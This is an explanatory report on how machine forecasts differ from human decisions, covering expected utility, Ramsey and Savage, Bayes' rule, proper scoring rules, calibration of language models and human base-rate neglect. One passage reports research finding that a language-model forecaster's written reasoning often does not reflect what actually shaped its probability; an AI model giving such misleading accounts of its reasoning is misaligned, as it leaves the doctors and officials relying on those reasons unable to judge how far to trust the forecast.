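# Machine prediction and human decision making: how they differ, and whether a predictor can be only decision support

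## The parts of a decision: options, outcomes, beliefs and values

Machine prediction is the use of a computer system, called a predictor, to estimate from existing data how likely something is, such as that a card payment is fraudulent, that a borrower will default, or that a patient has an infection. The predictor's output is one or more probabilities, called a forecast even when the thing being estimated is already true or false but unknown. Decision making is the wider activity of choosing what to do. A person who decides relies on beliefs about what is likely, but also ranks the possible results by how good or bad they are, and is accountable for the choice afterwards. Banks, hospitals and courts give forecasts to the people who decide, usually on the understanding that the machine only provides information for the person's choice. The central question is whether a system can provide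 forecasts without taking part in the decision.

### Options, states and outcomes

The usual vocabulary for the parts of a decision comes from decision theory, a field shared by philosophy, economics and statistics. Much of it goes back to the American statistician Leonard Savage, who introduced it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) with the example of an omelette. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook has three options: break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. There are two states of the world, because the egg is either good or rotten, and each option has an outcome in each state. If the egg is rotten, breaking it into the bowl destroys the five good eggs, while breaking it into the saucer saves them but leaves a saucer to wash. If the cook also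 does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelette, Savage lists four states instead of two.

Somebody has to draw up that list, and Savage had no rule for doing it. Taken to its limit, his scheme would have a person choose one policy for a whole lifetime, considering every possible state of the universe, which he called "utterly ridiculous". People instead work with small worlds, simplified to fit the problem, and he suspected that choosing how to simplify was a matter of judgement and experience. A system that estimates the chance that an egg is rotten works on a problem a person has already framed, and its estimate would not lead a cook to think of breaking the egg into a saucer first.

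Two sets of numbers complete the picture. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the lights of the person whose values count. It need not be money, and it need not be selfish: a parent may give a child's survival a higher utility than their own. The expected utility of an option is the sum of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability:

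EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here A is the option, the sum runs over every possible outcome o, P_A(o) is the probability of that outcome if the person takes option A, and U(o) is its utility. The expected utility rule is to choose the option with the highest total.

Utilities have to show how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If the walker assigns 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. So two people can share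 a forecast and rank the outcomes alike, but still have good reason to act differently because the gaps between their utilities differ. The zero point and the unit don't matter, because adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which option has the highest expected utility.

### A patient who may have an infection

From here on, this report uses a simplified medical example. A doctor sees a patient whose probability of infection is 0.15. Treatment removes the infection's harm but brings a loss of 10 units, which combines side effects, expense and trouble, whether or not the patient is infected. An untreated infection brings a loss of 100 units. With no infection and no treatment, the loss is 0.

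| Option | Infection (0.15) | No infection (0.85) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Do not treat | −100 | 0 | −15 |

Treating is the better option, although the patient is probably healthy.

The numbers in the table have different origins. The 0.15 is a claim about the world, and a machine could estimate it from the records of earlier patients. Laboratory tests could later show whether such estimates run too high or too low. The 10 and the 100 came from someone's values. Medical records may show how often an untreated infection puts people in hospital, but they do not determine how many days of nausea are worth accepting to avoid a given risk of that. The table also assumes that the treatment always works. That is a forecast too, but it is harder to make because it concerns the effect of an action. The doctor's choice does not alter the 0.15, because the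 patient already either has the infection or does not.

*Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) builds an economic theory of artificial intelligence on this split. In its model, prediction supplies information about the state of the world, and "judgement" is the work of finding out what each action is worth in each state. Judgement takes time and thought. In one example, a bank must approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank were certain that the payment was honest or that it was fraudulent, the right action would be obvious. When it is in doubt, it also has to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief. In the other example, from radiology, a machine might report that a mass in the liver has a 66.6 per cent chance of being benign, a 33.3 per cent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 per cent chance of not being real.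 Someone still has to compare a biopsy with doing nothing in each of the three states.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can do this second job. Their reason, in 2018, was that an AI had no way to work out a utility function that humans hold. Their model is built on this assumption, so the model cannot be evidence for it. The assumption can be challenged, because a machine can also try to predict what people want. Agrawal and colleagues also leave open which person should do the judging, the radiologist or someone involved later in treatment.

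### What Ramsey and Savage showed

A predictor outputs its probability as a number, but people seldom have such a number in their heads, so we need to explain what it means for a doctor's credence to be 0.15. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by what the person is ready to do because of it, such as place a bet. Someone who will pay at most 15 pence for a ticket worth one pound if it rains has a credence in rain of about 0.15.

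Money is a poor measure, because an extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one and because some people dislike betting. Ramsey therefore worked out a person's utilities first, from their choices among gambles, and then used the utilities to calculate their credences. Suppose someone is indifferent between an outcome with utility a for certain and a gamble that yields utility b if a proposition is true and c if it is false. Their credence in the proposition is then (a − c) / (b − c). Take a doctor who accepts the utilities in the infection example and is indifferent between treating, which yields −10 for certain, and waiting, which yields −100 if the patient has the infection and 0 if not. That doctor's credence in the infection is (−10 − 0) / (−100 − 0), or 0.1. A doctor who accepts the same utilities and prefers to treat has a credence above 0.1, even if they have never thought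 of a number.

Savage started from preferences alone. If a person would rather bet on rain than on snow to win the better of two prizes, then that person considers rain more likely than snow. Savage also required preferences to be consistent. One of his conditions rules out preferring a first option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Savage said that such a circle in his own preferences made him as uncomfortable as a contradiction in his beliefs, and that he never found it hard to reverse one of the three preferences. He then proved that if a person's preferences meet all the conditions, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, together with a utility scale on which the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Philosophers call this kind of result a representation theorem. An observer who saw only the person's choices could recover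 both the credences and the utilities behind them.

A drawback of the proof is that it requires preferences over some very odd options. Luce and Suppes objected in particular to acts that have the same outcome in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an act that brings total bliss to everyone, which would have to do so even in states where a meteor has wiped out the human race.

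Credences of this sort belong to a person. Savage held that two reasonable people with the same evidence may have different credences. On the rival view, which he called objectivistic, probabilities apply only to repeatable events such as coin tosses. The difference matters when a machine gives a doctor a 0.15 probability that a patient is infected. One natural reading of the figure is that about 15 in every 100 patients with similar records turned out to be infected. The doctor needs a degree of confidence about this patient, and may have noticed something that the records lack, so the doctor still has to decide whether to adopt the figure as a credence.

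Neither Ramsey nor Savage showed that people reason by multiplying probabilities and utilities. Savage wrote that his postulates, read as a prediction of behaviour, were "crude and shallow". He mainly used them to check his own decisions for consistency, much as one uses logic to check an argument. Ramsey's 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* similarly replaced the psychological reading in his earlier essay with one that treats the laws of probability as a condition of consistency. By 1986, three decades of experiments had found that people often violate Savage's postulates. Shafer's *Savage Revisited* (1986) argued that these experiments had also refuted assumptions on which Savage's case for the postulates as norms depended.

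Even when a person's choices are perfectly consistent, the fact that an observer can describe them with a probability function and a utility function does not mean that the person has either. Several philosophers have pointed this out, among them Jean Hampton, Lyle Zynda, and Christopher Meacham with Jonathan Weisberg. The same choices also fit a description on which the person breaks the laws of probability and does not maximise expected utility. Similarly, an engineer who can describe a program's outputs as maximising some quantity has not thereby shown that the program has beliefs or values.

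Consistency is also a minimal standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes expected utility as part of a minimal account of rationality that doesn't address which desires are appropriate or which beliefs are reasonable. A doctor who assigned an untreated infection a loss of 1 instead of 100, and treatment a loss of 10, would never treat but could still be entirely consistent. The rule combines the losses of 10 and 100 with the probability of 0.15, but it doesn't provide a way to find any of these numbers.

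### Forecasting, recommending and deciding

A hospital could give the same software any of three jobs. As a forecaster, the system displays only 0.15, and the doctor weighs the harms of treating against those of not treating. As a recommender, it displays the word "treat". Getting from 0.15 to that word requires weighing the harms, so a developer or a hospital committee must have entered weights for them beforehand or chosen a cut-off that implies them. As a decider, the system sends the order to the pharmacy, and treatment begins without anyone's agreement. The weights are again built into the software, and the doctor also loses the chance to refuse.

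From here on, "decision support" means information or advice given to a person who keeps both the authority and the practical ability to decide otherwise. Forecasts and recommendations can both qualify. Practical ability is harder to ensure than authority. A doctor with a few seconds for each alert has the authority to disagree but little opportunity to do so. A model's sophistication doesn't determine whether it supports decisions or makes them. Agrawal and colleagues contrast self-driving vehicles, which collect data, predict and act without a person in the loop, with image recognition and fraud detection, where prediction can be a standalone tool. All of these use the same kind of machine learning. In the hospital, adding a few lines of code that place an order whenever the probability passes a cut-off would turn the forecaster into a decider, even though its forecasts would stay the same.

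### The origin of decision support systems

The idea of a computer that helps people decide without deciding for them took shape in American business schools around 1970, before machine learning took its present form. Michael Scott Morton of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the field's founders, recalled in *Reflections of Decision Support Pioneers* that he had wanted to improve people's ability to deal with complex mental tasks. Gorry and Scott Morton (1971) complained in *A Framework for Management Information Systems* that fifteen years of computers in industry had done little to change how managers decide.

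Gorry and Scott Morton borrowed Herbert Simon's division of problem solving into intelligence (noticing that something calls for a decision), design (working out possible courses of action) and choice. A decision is fully structured if a set procedure can carry out all three phases. The standard example is reordering stock, where a formula gives the quantity to buy when supplies fall to a certain level. Decisions about mergers and new products are largely unstructured, and the manager has to contribute judgement, evaluation and a sense of what the problem is. For such decisions, Gorry and Scott Morton proposed interactive systems that would give managers models and ready access to data. They doubted that more or better information would help much by itself, because they thought most managers already had more than they could interpret and needed better ways of thinking it through.

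That working paper, from February 1971, used the name "management decision systems" for these tools. Accounts differ on who first used the term "decision support system". Many histories credit the version of the paper that the *Sloan Management Review* published later that year. The *Historical Overview of Decision Support Systems (DSS)* credits the British academic Peter Keen in the late 1970s, but that is too late, because the phrase was already in the title of Scott Morton's working paper *Decision support systems* (1973). In their 1978 book, Keen and Scott Morton gave the term an influential definition, which covered decisions in which computers and analytical aids can be of value "but where the manager's judgment is essential".

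Gorry and Scott Morton, founders of decision support, wrote that the line between structured and unstructured decisions "is moving down over time", with computers taking over decisions as they become structured. Reordering stock was once the job of a well-paid middle manager, whose skill could make a large difference to profits. By 1971 a formula did it better than most people for standard items. Gorry and Scott Morton added that building support systems speeds up this movement, because an analyst who wants to support a decision must first write down how the manager makes it. They weren't worried for managers, because they reckoned that for every problem solved there were ten more to work on.

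Stock control was a favourable case, however, because its goals were clear and the firm could state in advance what counted as a good solution. That left little to argue about once the procedure was written down. To turn the infection decision into a written procedure, a hospital would first need someone to set the 10 and the 100 on behalf of patients who may not agree on either number.

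## How a machine turns past data into a probability

In the infection example, the doctor started from a probability of 0.15. To see where such a figure can come from, suppose a hospital has records of 1,800 earlier patients with similar symptoms, 100 of whom were infected. Every patient had a quick test, which flagged 90 of the infected patients and 510 of the 1,700 others.

| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
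|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 510 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 1,190 | 1,200 |
| Total | 100 | 1,700 | 1,800 |

Before the test, a new patient from the same population has a prior probability of infection of 100/1,800, or about 0.056. If the test flags the patient, only the 600 flagged patients are relevant, and the posterior probability is 90/600, or 0.15. For a patient the test does not flag, it is 10/1,200, or about 0.008. Most flagged patients are healthy because healthy patients outnumbered infected ones 17 to 1 before the test.

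Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, gives the same answer from rates:

P(infected | flagged) = P(flagged | infected) × P(infected) / P(flagged)

The vertical bar means "given that". Here the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.056 / 0.333, which is again 0.15. The rule is easier to use with odds. The prior odds of infection are 1 to 17, and the test is three times as likely to flag an infected patient as a healthy one (90 per cent against 30 per cent). Multiplying the prior odds by three gives posterior odds of 3 to 17.

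The doctor's losses of 10 and 100 put the cut-off for treating at 0.1, so a flag changes the choice from waiting to treating.

### Fitting a model to past cases

Counting works when there is one test, but thirty yes-or-no measurements would have more than a billion possible combinations, most of which would match no past patient. A learned model replaces the table with a formula that uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to convert a patient's measurements into a number between 0 and 1. An algorithm runs the formula on past patients, compares each output with what happened, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the average penalty for error. Machine learning researchers call this penalty a loss, but it differs from the losses of 10 and 100 in the doctor's table. Nobody has to enter a prior, because the share of infected patients in the records already affects the fit.

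The choice of penalty determines whether the output is a probability. Suppose a forecaster has credence p that a patient is infected and reports q. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, charges the squared distance between the report and the outcome, with infection counted as 1 and no infection as 0. The forecaster therefore expects to pay

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

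The second term on the right doesn't depend on the report. The first is never negative and is zero only at q = p, so the forecaster does best by reporting p. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The same algebra explains the fitting. Among the 600 flagged patients, 15 per cent were infected, so the single number with the lowest average Brier score for that group is 0.15.

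Not every plausible penalty works. If the penalty were the distance between the report q and the outcome, not squared, the expected penalty at p = 0.15 would be 0.15 + 0.7q. This is lowest at q = 0, so a model fitted this way would give every flagged patient a zero probability of disease.

A fitted model rarely gives the true probabilities. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) explain that minimising a proper penalty finds the closest approximation to them that the chosen family of formulas allows. They add that a large remaining penalty is hard to interpret, because the outcomes could be close to random or could follow a pattern too complicated for the formula.

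Language models use a different proper rule, the logarithmic rule. Its penalty is −log q, where q is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The expected penalty, −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), is again lowest at q = p. The two rules differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. The Brier penalty for a yes-or-no question is never more than 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit and is infinite when the forecaster gave zero probability to something that then happened. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that the logarithmic rule is essentially the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability of the actual outcome. That is convenient when a model must spread its probability over tens of thousands of possible next words.

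### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A forecaster is calibrated if events forecast at 15 per cent happen 15 per cent of the time, and the same holds for every other probability the forecaster gives. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. To calculate it, an analyst sorts the forecasts into bins, often ten, finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that occurred, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it.

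A predictor can easily be well calibrated but useless. Gopalan and Hu point out that a predictor that gives everybody the average rate is perfectly calibrated. In the hospital, it would output 0.056 for all 1,800 patients, and 5.6 per cent of them would be infected. But the doctor would treat nobody, and the 100 untreated infections would bring a total loss of 10,000. A predictor that outputs 0.15 for flagged patients and 0.008 for the rest is also perfectly calibrated. The doctor who follows it treats 600 patients and misses 10 infections, for a total loss of 7,000. The second predictor has a better Brier score, at 0.048 against 0.052, but a reader might not guess from those scores that its total loss is 30 per cent lower.

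Averages can also hide errors about particular groups. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease predictor that is calibrated over the whole population but miscalibrated for the few patients with a certain medical history. Multicalibration is a stronger requirement, under which a predictor must be calibrated within each of many groups. Somebody still has to choose the groups, and the data limit how many there can be.

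### What calibration offers to people with different utilities

A developer who trains a predictor seldom knows the utilities of everyone who will use it. If the predictor is perfectly calibrated, each user can treat its forecasts as true probabilities. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two resulting guarantees, which hold for any set of losses. The user's average loss will be what the forecasts implied ("no surprises"), and no other way of turning those forecasts into actions would have done better ("no regrets").

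The second guarantee covers only people who have no information beyond the forecast. A doctor who also examines the patient may do better. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) proves with a formal example that the forecasts can also be more useful to one person than to another. If treatment brought a loss of 20 instead of 10, the cut-off would be 0.2. The quick test would then never change the decision, since even flagged patients have a probability of only 0.15.

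Real predictors are only roughly calibrated, so it matters how much a user can lose by trusting them. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives the example of a predictor that forecasts 0.4 half the time, when the true rate is 0.2, and 0.6 the other half, when the true rate is 0.8. Its expected calibration error is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.5 loses nothing, because both forecasts are still on the correct side of the cut-off. Someone with a cut-off of 0.3 would take an umbrella on days with a forecast of 0.4, when the true chance of rain is too low to justify it.

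Hu and Wu therefore measure the most that any user could gain per decision from having the forecasts corrected. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, they show that this gain is at most twice the expected calibration error. Even a calibration error of 0.03, which would be very good for a language model, allows an average loss of up to 0.06 of the payoff range. In the infection example, the range is 100 units, so the average loss could be as high as 6 units per patient, compared with a loss of only 10 from treatment itself.

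No finite set of past forecasts is enough to estimate the worst case, as Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues explain, because the definition allows arbitrary corrections, including ones that treat a forecast of 0.1500 quite differently from one of 0.1501. Estimation becomes manageable if corrections must keep the forecasts in order, so that a higher forecast never ends up below a lower one. Isotonic regression, a standard method for repairing forecasts, already does this, and Gopalan and colleagues prove that its repaired forecasts do nearly as well as the best such correction for every user at once. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) instead limits the users to people with a small number of possible actions. Its "decision calibration" requires only that the forecasts give these people an accurate idea of what their choices will lose them on average. The data needed then depend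 on the number of actions, so the standard is much easier to meet for a doctor who can only treat or wait.

None of these standards protects a user from a supplier with interests of its own. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) analyses a sender who can choose any predictor that is close enough to decision-calibrated, and who picks the one that leads other people to act as the sender wants. In the infection example, a software supplier that earned money from each treatment could pick 240 unflagged patients at random, about 2 of them infected, and give them the same forecast as the flagged patients. The combined group would have 92 infections among 840 people, so the forecast would be 0.11, which is perfectly calibrated and just above the doctor's cut-off. The doctor would treat 840 patients instead of 600, and the total loss would rise from 7,000 to 9,200. The software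 would have displayed only probabilities, and a calibration check would find nothing wrong.

### How a language model becomes a forecaster

A language model is a learned model of text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it processes a very large collection of documents and, at each point, outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the logarithmic penalty on the token that actually comes next. When a multiple-choice question is followed by "Answer:", the probabilities that the resulting model, called a base model, gives to A, B, C and D serve as a forecast of which answer is correct.

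Two papers give reasons why training a model to continue text might also calibrate its answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue for one weak form of calibration. If a model gives too much total probability to the statements it rates as likely, scaling all those probabilities down a little would lower its logarithmic penalty. Training that has gone well should already have made such a simple improvement. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to the meaning of whole answers. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of a certain kind, such as lowering every 70 per cent confidence to 60, would reduce its penalty. They assume that training finds these corrections, and support the assumption with experiments.

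Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests. They sampled 50 answers to each question and measured the model's confidence in an answer by the share of samples with the same meaning. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even small ones. When the same models reasoned step by step about mathematics problems, their calibration got worse. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted this, because a model that must work through a problem cannot estimate beforehand which answer it will reach. The questions all had known answers, so the results don't establish that base models are calibrated about future events.

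Few people use base models. Developers first use post-training to turn them into assistants that follow instructions. This usually includes fine-tuning on examples of good responses and then reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses and the algorithm makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward may reflect human raters' preferences or whether the answer is correct. Neither reward is a proper scoring rule for the model's confidence. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential language model tests they examined use this kind of scoring.

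*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the public base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Post-training made every model more accurate but less well calibrated. For the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models, accuracy rose from 63 to 69 per cent while expected calibration error rose from 0.07 to 0.17. The chat format accounted for a small part of the increase in calibration error. The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. The average gap was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence.

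Post-training need not have this effect. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model and found that fine-tuning on example responses, which keeps the logarithmic penalty, harmed calibration much less than a later stage that optimised for preferences. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state its confidence with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward for being correct. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, this model's expected calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correctness, and the two models were about equally accurate.

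Developers can use the same method to train a model directly on forecasting. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-OSS-120B, a public OpenAI model that had already been through post-training. They collected about 8,000 yes-or-no questions from news events whose outcomes were already known, such as whether the American government would suspend its 50 per cent tariffs on Indian imports before March 2026. The model received only information from before a cut-off date. It produced eight forecasts for each question, and the algorithm made those that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

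On 965 new questions, training with the Brier rule lowered the Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165 and expected calibration error from 0.110 to 0.057. A forecaster who always said 0.285, the share of those events that happened, would have had a Brier score of 0.204. The version trained with the logarithmic rule had almost the same Brier score but a lower calibration error, 0.043. Another strictly proper rule, which concentrates on forecasts near 0.5, left calibration error at 0.095. In theory, reporting the true probability gives the best expected score under all these rules, so the differences come from how a limited amount of training responds to each. Turtel and colleagues trained most versions only once, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, also trained a model on questions made from news reports and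 found that the improvement in calibration carried over to tests unrelated to forecasting.

A language model can give written reasons for its probability, but those reasons may not reflect how it reached that probability. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* by removing articles from the material given to a forecasting model. In 23 per cent of the cases where the removal had a large effect on the forecast, the written reasoning did not change to match. They also found that the forecast was largely fixed before the reasoning began. A doctor or an official who reads the reasons to decide how far to trust the probability may therefore be relying on reasons that had little effect on it.

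### Changed populations, rare events and questions without a reference class

This method relies on new cases resembling the old ones. Suppose the hospital's software moves to a clinic where only 20 of every 1,800 patients are infected, and the test flags the same proportions of infected and healthy patients as before. It will flag 18 infected patients and 534 healthy ones, so a flagged patient's probability of infection is about 0.03, but the software still outputs 0.15. A doctor who trusts it treats all 552 flagged patients and misses 2 infections, for a total loss of 5,720. Treating nobody would have led to a loss of 2,000.

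Researchers call this distribution shift. Someone who knew the clinic's infection rate could correct the forecast with Bayes' rule, by replacing the prior odds of 1 to 17 with 1 to 89. If a new strain also changed how often the test detects an infection, that correction would fail too. Language models have the same weakness. The model that Damani and colleagues trained with a Brier penalty had a calibration error of 0.03 on the kind of question it was trained on, but averaged 0.21 on six other sets of questions. That was still much lower than the 0.46 of the model rewarded only for correctness.

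The probabilities of rare events are hard to learn even when conditions have not changed. If an event has a true probability of 1 in 100,000 and a model says 1 in 1,000, the expected Brier score worsens by only about one millionth, so training does almost nothing to correct the error. Yet someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster would be relying on a figure a hundred times too high. Turtel and colleagues, for numerical reasons, treated every forecast below 0.001 as 0.001 when calculating rewards, so their training could not distinguish between such forecasts. Past outcomes are also a poor check. Even if forecasts of 0.001 for 1,000 independent events are all exactly right, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the events happens.

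Facts that rarely appear in the training text are similarly difficult. Kalai and colleagues build on Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen exactly once indicates how much remains unseen. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to answer at least 20 per cent of birthday questions incorrectly, because one person's birthday can't be inferred from other people's.

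The hardest questions have no obvious reference class, meaning a group of past cases in which the event's frequency could serve as its probability. Even ordinary questions can have several reference classes. Gopalan and Hu note that one calibrated predictor may put tomorrow's chance of rain at 60 per cent and another at 30 without contradiction, because each groups tomorrow with a different set of days. For the tariff question, a forecaster could look at how often governments suspend tariffs, how often this president reverses a decision, or how often anything in the news happens before its deadline. These frequencies would differ, and the data don't determine which group is right. There is a separate dispute about whether people can do better by reasoning from a theory of the particular case.

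A language model will still produce a probability for the tariff question, but the single outcome can't show whether that probability was right. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) states that a forecast of 0.7 "is calibrated only in aggregate". Developers therefore check forecasts about politics, business, science and sport together. But *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) argues that the forecasting ability of language models depends on the kind of question, so a model with a good overall record may still forecast trade policy badly. An importer deciding whether to delay a shipment has to judge whether the overall record applies to this tariff.

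## How people form beliefs and decide from them

An importer who sees a forecast of 0.7 that the government will suspend a tariff still has to decide whether to book a ship. At some point the importer takes it as settled that the tariff will or won't be suspended, and moves on to other questions. People have degrees of confidence, much as a predictor outputs probabilities, but they also have beliefs, which are things they take to be true and are ready to reason from and act on.

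### Why a high credence is not yet a belief

One simple proposal is that believing something means having a credence in it above a threshold, such as 0.95. *The relationship between belief and credence* (Jackson, 2020) surveys the arguments about this proposal, the best known of which is the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 chance of losing, so someone with a threshold of 0.95 believes of each ticket that it will lose. If a person who should believe two things should also believe them both together, this person should believe that every ticket will lose, while knowing that one will win. Any higher threshold below 1 leads to the same contradiction in a large enough lottery.

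The same thing happens in the hospital. Each of the 1,200 patients whom the quick test did not flag has a 0.992 chance of being healthy. A doctor with a threshold of 0.95 would believe that each of them is healthy and therefore conclude that all 1,200 are, even though about 10 of them have the infection.

Setting the threshold at 1 avoids the contradiction, but people are not certain of most of what they believe, and under decision theory they would have to bet on each belief at any odds. Some philosophers instead give up the rule for combining beliefs. They can point to someone who writes a long book and believes every claim in it, but admits in the preface that there is probably a mistake somewhere. If the book makes 300 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, the chance that all of them are true is about 5 per cent. So the lottery paradox shows only that the threshold proposal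 and the combining rule can't both be right. But giving up the rule makes planning awkward, because a plan usually depends on several assumptions being true together.

A few philosophers, including Richard Jeffrey and Richard Pettigrew, have been sympathetic to the view that people have only credences. They have a good argument, which Jackson calls the Bayesian challenge. If a belief supports the same action as the credence, it is unnecessary, and if it supports a different one, the person should act on the credence. A common answer is that people have limited time and memory, and belief lets them ignore small chances of error when they reason.

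### Acceptance, intention and limited time

Suppose a doctor has 20 patients on a ward, each of whom may or may not have the infection. There are more than a million combinations, too many to prepare a staffing plan for each, so the doctor treats some questions as settled. For tonight's plan, the doctor may assume that a patient with a 0.15 chance of infection is infected and reserve a single room, but would refuse to enter that patient in a register of confirmed cases.

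The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this acceptance in a context. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992), he argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another. On the ward, the pressure is that leaving an infected patient among the others would do more harm than wasting a room. The doctor accepts that the patient is infected without believing it, but is doing more than supposing or pretending, because the doctor commits a room and staff time to it.

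Forming an intention also lets people stop deliberating. Bratman (1987) describes intentions as elements of partial plans, which help people organise what they do over time and with others. Once the doctor intends to treat a patient, there is no need to keep comparing treatment with waiting. The doctor can choose a dose, and the pharmacist and nurses can plan around the decision. If a late result then lowers the probability of infection from 0.15 to 0.14, a predictor can update its forecast with very little computation, but the doctor has good reason to leave the decision alone, because intentions that changed with every new number would be useless for planning. If the result lowers the probability to 0.02, far below the cut-off of 0.1, the doctor should reconsider, because it would be dangerous never to revise an intention.

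A forecast therefore differs in kind from an acceptance or an intention, because a probability of 0.15 leaves both possibilities open, while a plan treats one of them as settled. Software can also keep to a plan, so this difference does not separate machines from people. In 1988, Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack used his theory to design a planner for artificial agents with limited computing time. If a hospital connected such a planner to its infection software, the combined system would make plans as well as forecasts.

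### How people depart from Bayes' rule

People often go wrong when they combine a general frequency with evidence about a particular case. The standard demonstration is a problem from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In a city, 85 per cent of the cabs are Blue and 15 per cent are Green. A cab hits someone at night and drives away. A witness says it was Green, and a court finds that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. People are asked how likely it is that the cab was Green.

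In 100 such accidents, with cabs of each colour involved in proportion to their numbers, the witness would say "Green" for 12 of the 15 Green cabs and, by mistake, for 17 of the 85 Blue ones. The cab would be Green in 12 of those 29 cases, or 41 per cent. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, reports that 147 people answered the problem across three studies. Both the median and the most common answer were 80 per cent, which is the witness's accuracy with no allowance for the scarcity of Green cabs, a mistake called base-rate neglect.

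Bar-Hillel argues that people ignore the base rate because it seems irrelevant to them. In one test, she kept the numbers but changed the story to a pumping station with two motors, one of which had caused 85 per cent of past breakdowns. An imperfect device pointed to the other motor. The breakdown record seems to be evidence about each motor, and the median answer was 40 per cent, almost exactly right. Other stories worked less well. Across seven problems designed to make the two pieces of information seem equally relevant, the median answer was 60 per cent.

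Experience helps less than one might expect. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) used the same numbers in a neutral setting and showed participants the true answer after each of 200 rounds. The average estimate fell only from 64 per cent to 54 per cent. A second group, who never received the figures of 15 and 80 per cent and had to learn from the outcomes alone, ended at 46 per cent. A third group received the figures, along with a message telling them if their first answer was wrong, and ended at 43 per cent. Confidence in a mistaken first answer was evidently the main obstacle. When participants could stop looking at outcomes and lock in an estimate, only half of those with the figures looked at more than 20 rounds, compared with 94 per cent of those without them.

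Some people dispute that 80 is a mistake. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has pointed out that a single event, such as this cab being Green, has no probability on the view Savage called objectivistic. He has also argued that the errors shrink when researchers ask about frequencies instead. His first point applies less to the study by Esponda and colleagues, whose participants faced the same problem 200 times and could compare their estimates with a real frequency.

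Base-rate neglect is a difference of degree between people and models. People can get close to 41 per cent by counting outcomes, and a fitted model does roughly the same. How much the error matters depends on the decision. A doctor who ignored the base rate might give a flagged patient a 0.9 chance of infection instead of 0.15. If the cut-off for treatment were below 0.15, the doctor would correctly treat the patient either way. If it were 0.2, the doctor would treat all 600 flagged patients even though waiting had the lower expected loss.

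People also vary more than copies of one program do. In *Extracting Models From Data Sets*, Fréchette, Vespa and Yuksel (2025) gave participants identical data and found that they were, on average, very good at detecting statistical patterns. But participants disagreed about which variables predicted the outcome, and some relied on irrelevant ones.

### Believing what one would like to be true

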